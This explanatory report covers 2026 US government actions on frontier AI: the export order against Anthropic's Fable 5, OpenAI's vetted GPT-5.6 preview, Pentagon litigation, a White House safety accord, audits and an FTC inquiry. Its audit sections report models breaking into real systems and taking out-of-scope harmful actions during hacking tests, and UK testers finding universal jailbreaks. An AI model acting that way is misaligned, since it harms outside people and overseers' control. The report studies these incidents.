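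Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has often accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. That is slow but possible, yet the rules don't count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is a good argument about the text of the rules but less reassuring about the risk, since distillation works well enough that developers work hard to stop it.

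Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for Commerce, based on the models' answers. If a controlled item includes software for cyberattacks, an answer that explains how to build that software might be "technology", and sending it abroad would be an export. Most answers, such as recipes or history essays, would not qualify because they don't help anyone attack a network. Commerce would therefore have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, the same factual question the two sides were disputing over the jailbreak. Lutnick instead named the models themselves in his letter and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help make.

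Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard Law Review essay found its basis "novel and uncertain". They disagree less than those phrases suggest. Rozenshtein was writing on 15 June, before the letter's text was public, and mostly compared the order with the Pentagon's weaker case against Anthropic earlier in the year. He already had doubts about remote use. The essay could draw on the letter, which used the broadest theory available and explained it least. On the published arguments, Commerce had a strong claim over the weights, a possible claim over some answers, and a weak claim over ordinary use of Fable 5, on which the shutdown depended.

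The letter might also have faced a First Amendment challenge. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that courts have treated published code as protected speech and that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

### The rule that Commerce abandoned and the bill that Congress hasn't passed

The Biden administration had tried to address part of this problem publicly through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which added the weights of advanced AI models to the list of controlled technology. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. Thirteen months later, the Commerce Department used a private letter to impose a restriction that went further than the rule, which had covered weights but not the use of a model over the internet.

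Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing the rule, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) likewise describes the control on weights as unenforced. The rule's status is therefore less clear than the word "rescinded" suggests. If it remains on the books, a later administration could resume enforcing it more easily than it could write a new one, though the rule would still not cover open-weight models.

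The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over the use of controlled American technology from abroad. According to PolicyRisk's *Remote Access Security Act*, the department could require a licence for remote access to that technology when certain foreign persons could use it to threaten national security or human rights. A House committee approved the bill 51 to 0 in April 2025, according to Open States, and the full House passed it in January 2026. A Senate version went to the Banking Committee in December 2025, and Mayer Brown still listed the legislation as pending at the end of June 2026. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in January 2027.

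Critics of the order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power, arguing that the House would not otherwise have voted to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The bill also wouldn't have settled the whole dispute, because Commerce would still have had to show that Fable 5 was a controlled item.

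### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Anthropic, which had recently filed for a stock-market listing, complied with the order and negotiated. Its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers working from Canada, lost access to Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Its lawyers argued that the government had exceeded its authority and that no export classification covered models hosted in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes the complaint). They also argued that Fable 5's answers were informational material, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions.

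Commerce lifted the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case. By 31 July its lawyers were discussing the dismissal in the legal press, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department avoided a ruling on a legal theory it could use again. A company hit by a short restriction will usually struggle to get a ruling, because the damage happens in days and courts take weeks or months.

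Four members of the House, two from each party, had meanwhile sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), asks for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. It also asks whether officials judged other models by the same standard and whether Commerce followed the interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies.

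Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified at a House hearing in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily get the same review. An application from Anthropic to sell Fable 5 abroad would therefore have faced more review than the decision to stop it. Kessler's answer described the usual practice for these letters, but the members had asked about a separate process in the emerging-technology statute, which Lutnick had also relied on.

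Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risk. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the president's June order. This is the clearest public statement by an official that a company that stays out of the voluntary review might face a compulsory restriction.

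### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

The export order was the second time in four months that the government had used a national-security power against Anthropic. The first arose from a dispute over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, but Amodei refused.

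On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this timeline from the court's opinion. No American business had received such a label before. The label stopped defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose business from many companies as well as the military. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

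Hegseth had used two different statutes, which is why Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The courts have reached opposite results.

| | Label under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Label under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First decision | Judge blocked the label on 26 March | Judges declined to suspend the label on 8 April |
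| Main ruling | Label unlawful, August | Label lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Appeals | Government appealed the March decision on 2 April | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found in March that the department was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press. She called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Her August ruling emphasised that Pentagon officials had kept seeking work with Anthropic after labelling it a risk. She thought they were unlikely to have done so if they believed the company might sabotage its software (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

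The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the department. Its majority held that officials had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in military systems. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the ruling supports keeping Claude out of military systems, whatever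 happens in California.

### Was the export order retaliation?

Hegseth made the suspicion easy to believe when he wrote, after the export order, that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, although Jassy had told Bessent that all of them worried him. Sacks had also accused Anthropic in 2025 of scaring people about AI to shape regulation in its favour.

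Revenge alone doesn't explain the order well. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had good reason to want Fable 5 to succeed. Commerce issued the order, while the contract dispute was with the Pentagon. Lutnick lifted the order within three weeks, and Sacks denied that it was connected to the dispute. On the day Mythos 5 came back, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic wasn't the only developer under pressure by then.

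The feud most likely affected how much officials trusted Anthropic. They had one afternoon to decide whether to believe the company's claim that a jailbreak was minor. They had spent months in court against it and had just learned that it had added partners to a list they had approved. A developer on better terms with the White House might have got a few more days to prove its point. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the threat it saw, the steps needed to remove it and the likelihood that other models had the same problem.

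## OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and customers approved by the government

On 26 June 2026, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 customers instead of the public. The administration had asked for the limit and was vetting the customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. No statute or published order required OpenAI to agree.

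### From the request to general release

OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown on 12 June, and the White House had seen what the model could do. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and that of the National Cyber Director.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the limited release on Wednesday 24 June. The same day, he spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic 12 days earlier. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relays a stronger account, in which Lutnick warned OpenAI not to proceed without approval from more agencies, even though the company had already shared its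 plans with senior officials.

In a memo on Thursday, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI's public announcement on Friday, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government.

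OpenAI executives told reporters that the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback, but that they couldn't give details of how the White House approved customers (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, a WIRED story). OpenAI still controlled access unless officials could remove a name from the list, which would have given them a veto. Altman's memo is probably better evidence than the executives' account, because he had less reason to be diplomatic with his own staff. No customer is publicly known to have been turned down.

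OpenAI did not name the first customers, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. The company planned to add more the following week, including some from abroad. But Quartz (2026) still reported roughly 20 customers on 9 July, so it is unclear whether the list grew.

CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced a general release for that Thursday, 9 July. It released the model on that date, ending the 13-day preview.

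The two sides described the outcome differently. OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*), but a White House official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI had reason to reassure customers that the new model wasn't about to disappear as Fable 5 had, while the White House had reason to deny giving permission because the president's June order disclaimed any mandatory preclearance. OpenAI's behaviour fits its own account better, since it set a public date only after the extra tests and meetings.

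### How dangerous the model was

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes. Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the cheapest and fastest. OpenAI rated all three "High" for hacking under its own safety rules, below the top level, "Critical", which Astra later reached. A model is rated High if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

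To test whether Sol reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI had it attack widely used and well-protected software, including the browsers Chromium and Firefox, in runs that lasted several days. Sol found bugs and built parts of exploits but never produced a complete, working one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) attributes this to weak judgement about which leads to pursue. A better set-up might have compensated for that weakness, so the tests don't establish the most Sol could do. OpenAI acknowledged that its thresholds can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. It gave this uncertainty as a reason of its own for a phased release, so it might have limited access somewhat even if nobody had asked it to.

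Outside tests differed on how much Sol improved on GPT-5.5, which had been on general sale since April. The security company Irregular had Sol look for unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, compared with 11 of 205 for GPT-5.5, but the older model had found the most severe flaws. Irregular judged Sol's abilities to be equal to or slightly stronger than GPT-5.5's. UK AISI found a larger gap. Sol completed the institute's 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5.

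Officials justified the request by comparing Sol to Anthropic's Mythos. One source told Axios they intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The British result supports the comparison, since the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same attack six times in ten. OpenAI also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing, while producing about a third as much text.

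The comparison is much less convincing for the smaller models, which OpenAI also held back. During the preview, the public couldn't use Luna, even though it did worse on OpenAI's set of hacking challenges than GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Officials may have asked for this, or OpenAI may have preferred to launch the three models together.

### What changed in 13 days

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with officials, but he didn't name any. The best public evidence comes from comparing OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) of 26 June with the updated card that came with the general release.

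The High rating is the same in both cards. The July card adds a headline claim that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than those of earlier models, but the safeguards may have been equally strict in June. It also mentions an option to retry a blocked request on a weaker model. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 81.6% of a set of difficult hacking examples in the June card and 80.6% in the July card, so there is no sign that it improved.

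Two other changes look more like something officials would have wanted. Individuals in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for defenders now had to turn on extra account protection to keep access to the strongest models. OpenAI also wrote that it was taking steps to restrict access for high-risk organisations and in high-risk countries. Lutnick had raised a similar worry about Anthropic's models reaching foreign military intelligence. Neither card links these changes to the government, so the connection is a guess.

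The July card also describes UK AISI's attacks on the safeguards. In every round, its testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's skills intact. The testers had help that a criminal would lack, including a view of the safety monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported and released the model, though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

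This is hard to reconcile with how officials treated Fable 5. They restricted that model over a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, exposed little, and they reportedly asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass. Less than a month later, they let GPT-5.6 go on general sale even though British testers had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks and expected to find more. Officials may have learned from the first case that no model could meet the stricter demand. They may also have seen CAISI results that the public hasn't. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated the two companies alike.

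The government's review accounted for only part of the 13 days. Four private firms had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June and continued for more than a month. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. Some of this work would probably have delayed the release even without the review.

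### The request and the order

President Trump's order of 2 June had described a voluntary process, but the framework for it wasn't due until 1 August. Officials therefore improvised a process that only partly matched the order.

| | Under the order | With GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the review | The developer submits a model | OpenAI previewed the model, then two White House offices asked for limits |
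| Who decides that a model is covered | The NSA's director, using classified tests | No announced decision |
| Who tests | Federal officials, for up to 30 days | CAISI, with no announced limit |
| When partners get the model | After the government's period of access | While government testing continued |
| Who chooses the partners | Developer and government together | OpenAI proposed names and the government responded |

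Practice came closest to the order's text in the last row. If a company proposes names and an agency comments on them, the two could fairly be described as choosing together. Some of what critics disliked was also in the order from the start. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that the order gives no criteria for selecting trusted partners, so even a finished framework might have left OpenAI unsure whom to select.

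On the day the president signed the order, OpenAI published a policy paper arguing that CAISI, a civilian body, rather than the NSA, should oversee frontier models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman still praised the order, writing that it "gets the balance right". The improvised process suited OpenAI in one respect, because CAISI did the publicly known testing of GPT-5.6 three weeks later.

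But developers had trouble telling who was in charge. Egypt Independent's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), a CNN story, reported that AI companies were confused because the White House had made this request while the Commerce Department had issued the order against Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's call added to the confusion, because OpenAI had already agreed to what two White House offices wanted and he told it that this wasn't enough.

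### What OpenAI could have refused

OpenAI could have refused all of this without breaking any known law. The June order gave officials no power to require a licence, so the company could have put GPT-5.6 on general sale on 26 June, or chosen its own preview customers without telling anyone their names. It could also have kept its engineers in California, since its testing agreement with CAISI was voluntary.

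If OpenAI had refused, it would probably have received an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received. Lutnick could have sent it the same day, with the same threat of penalties. OpenAI might have had a decent case in court, because it is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. But a court would probably have taken longer to rule than the couple of weeks Altman expected to lose by agreeing.

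In hindsight, the choice was closer than it must have looked in June. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for about 19 days, and OpenAI's preview lasted 13. Refusing would have kept GPT-5.6 off general sale for fewer days on average, unless the chance of an order was above roughly 70%. This comparison ignores OpenAI's sales to preview customers.

OpenAI had more reason to agree than that figure suggests. On 26 June Fable 5 was still offline, with no end date, so OpenAI had to allow for a ban lasting months. Withdrawing a model also does more damage than postponing one, since customers have already built it into their products. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 in the meantime. According to CNN's source, the company agreed because it saw the limit as a path to a public launch during a "strange moment" with no real federal rules.

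OpenAI still objected publicly, writing in its announcement that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. Altman likewise told staff in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

### Was it a good arrangement?

The best argument for this process is the comparison with what happened to Anthropic. Nobody lost a product they were already using, and engineers and officials discussed the model before the launch instead of during an emergency. Altman later described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He was still dealing with the same officials, so his praise is weak evidence. The speed of the process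 is better evidence, since it took 13 days, less than half of the 30 that the order allows for government access alone.

The preview mainly allowed time for testing and probably did little for defenders. Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview for about two months, and open-source maintainers still fell far behind with their patches. Twenty customers with two weeks could not have done much better. OpenAI didn't name those customers, so it isn't clear how many were defenders.

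Critics objected most to the lack of rules. Officials published no criteria for approving customers or ending the preview, and announced no deadline or appeal process. Roytburg and Nolan reported concerns that this much discretion lets the government decide which companies reach the market, and that companies it rejects have no legal recourse. They quoted Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the system an "informal" licensing regime. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, expected arbitrary use of export controls to make companies slow down new models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes him comparing the threat to a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab.

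Ball's phrase fits the customer list better than the release. Altman told his staff that each preview customer needed government approval, as under a licence, although OpenAI faced no legal penalty for going without it. The lack of a deadline mattered less in this case because the preview ended about when Altman had hoped. But OpenAI could station experts in Washington, and its chief executive could speak to cabinet secretaries. A smaller developer could do neither, and might wait much longer for an answer.

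Altman said that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". This process was quick, but it was hardly understandable if OpenAI's own executives couldn't explain how officials approved customers. Nobody can judge its fairness without knowing who asked for access and who got it.

A possible conflict of interest makes fairness more important. During the same weeks, news reports claimed that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake. Altman told CNBC that the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies", but Quartz wrote that he confirmed talks about a government stake were continuing. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would profit from the company's sales while still being able to ask Anthropic or Google to delay their models.

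## The White House accord of September 2026 and outside audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Unlike the disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which were about particular models, the accord covers how companies supervise themselves. The developers promised to put controls on their own work and let outsiders check them.

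### What the companies signed

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a document of two pages, including a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Each company is supposed to have four layers of oversight:

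1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
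4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The line about entering computer systems came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reported that models under test had reached systems outside the test environment.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense "to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

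Trump also signed the accord, but the terms given in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI, put duties only on the companies. The government did not promise to keep auditors' findings confidential or not to issue another export order like the one against Fable 5. The companies mainly got a public sign that the administration would rather not regulate them. According to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

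The accord doesn't say how independent an auditor must be, whether anyone will publish the results, or what happens to a company that ignores them. The most serious gap is the standard for the audit. Auditors are to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends. A developer could therefore pass with one crude filter that works as designed, but not with a much more ambitious system that sometimes fails. Financial auditors have less of this problem because accounting rules specify what a company's books should look like.

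### The task force and its deadlines

Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, is also one of its leaders. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

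Before its first official meeting, the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces this action to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The accord's four layers include no duty to report incidents to the government, so within about two weeks of the signing, officials were asking for more than the companies had promised.

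On 15 October the task force adopted its charter. It also asked the president's science council for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force agreed some with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. (SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, takes the place of xAI on this list.) Stan gives the commitments from the White House statement:

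| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

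Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor, though Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators at work. It is also a little odd that companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls. The auditors could usefully help write those standards, but they would then be checking compliance with rules they had helped to make. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet all five of its deadlines without a completed audit.

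### Auditing a company and testing a model

A model test, such as those CAISI and UK AISI run, examines what a model does when given a task, while an audit examines the organisation around the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides the subject into controls on the model, on the wider system, such as filters and monitoring, and on governance, such as who can approve a release.

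Anthropic had a failure that a model test would miss. The company runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on about 133 million chats with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A tester who attacked the public product during those months would have met working filters and could have scored them well. An auditor would have had a decent chance of finding the gap by listing every route by which people reached the models, then asking for proof that the filters were on for each.

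A test of Claude Mythos 5 shows the reverse. UK AISI asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with its hacking safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). An auditor checking the set-up beforehand would have found everything as intended, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. The problem was the model's behaviour, which could only be discovered by running it. At a rate of nine in 43, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem.

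Some failures are of both kinds. In three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests because an outside partner's test environment was accidentally connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed these incidents and the British one to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An audit might have caught the accidental connection, while the willingness to do harm might have shown up in a model test.

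These incidents also show that an outside review can help before it begins. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While preparing transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, it noticed a batch that the search had missed, which led to a fourth case. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

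### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving METR staff access similar to its own employees', and linked this to its promise in the accord (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

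OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) states that each assessor works within an agreed scope.

| Arrangement | Can the company block publication? | Can it remove material? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | Yes | Yes, any part |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | No | Yes, certain sensitive findings |
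| OpenAI's four assessors | No, but it can ask for a delay | Yes, confidential information |

The right to remove material can keep important evidence out of a published audit. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, it could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed the cuts and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

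In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such connections would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

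Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look. Six people spending one minute on each would need nearly 13 working years. Anthropic had Claude read them, and an outside evaluator would probably also need an AI model and have to trust it.

The point about authority also seems right. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors as a developer can dismiss evaluators. The evidence on independence is more mixed, because METR has since published findings unfavorable to Anthropic.

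### What METR found in October

In August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of mid-July. The report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend.) The rating rests on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from other kinds of misalignment.

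On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

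This is more useful than a pass or fail. If a model is safe mainly because of what it can't do, the finding gets weaker with each more capable release, and Anthropic had already launched newer models by the time the review came out. Nobody outside the company could have learned about the monitoring from the public report, because it didn't include the relevant examples.

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge its reasoning but had little chance of spotting anything Anthropic had overlooked or left out. They did the work before METR's staff got their wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The company deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear. Still, a veto makes the published record hard to interpret,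 because the public might never hear of a blocked review.

METR's companion review from November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the risk that AI could automate AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A second opinion is useful on such questions because a company has an interest in concluding that it hasn't crossed its own thresholds.

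### How a promise can acquire legal force

Nobody can sue a company simply for breaking the accord, which created no new regulatory requirements. A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences in at least three ways.

Consumer-protection law applies most directly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer advertises that an independent auditor checks its controls but never gives the auditor access, it has misled customers who chose its chatbot partly because of that claim. The FTC could act even though no law required an audit.

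The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must first get an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

Most of the accord would be hard to enforce under the law on deception, because a phrase such as "robust internal controls" is too vague to prove false. The December deadlines are more useful, since a company's claim to have hired an auditor can be checked. The signatories also wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which would make it harder for the companies to argue later that customers paid no attention to the commitments. But because the law mainly punishes misleading claims, a company that openly admitted missing a deadline or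 dropping the audit would face much less legal risk.

An agency could also require its AI suppliers, through its contracts, to have the four layers, just as agencies can require suppliers to join a voluntary review. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lied about having them to get paid could owe three times the government's losses. Such a requirement would matter less to a developer with few federal customers.

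Congress or a state could also turn the promises into law, a step anticipated in the accord. California and New York already have laws on publishing safety plans. A discouraging federal precedent dates from July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden. Of those seven, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed again in 2026, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Biden issued the order three months later but left office without the legislation, and Trump revoked the order.

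### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC is already investigating two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent both companies subpoenas over possible violations of consumer-protection law. A subpoena legally requires the recipient to provide evidence and doesn't mean the agency has found wrongdoing.

The FTC's aims are less certain. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and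 change how it designs its models.

The FTC's inquiry began in the summer, before anyone signed the accord, so it can't have started as a way to enforce the accord. It shows that the FTC is willing to use its existing powers on AI safety. If the reports about the documents are right, investigators could compare what the companies told customers about safeguards with the companies' internal records. They could also argue that a practice was unfair because it caused serious harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid, even if the company had broken no promise.

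The FTC chairman sits on the task force, which wants companies to report incidents promptly. The FTC reportedly wants documents about incidents, so a developer that tells the task force about a model's misbehaviour may be giving evidence to a leader of the agency investigating it. The FTC can demand many of these records anyway, so the extra risk is mostly in reporting incidents that investigators don't yet know to ask about.

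## The National Security Agency's request to pause cryptography research

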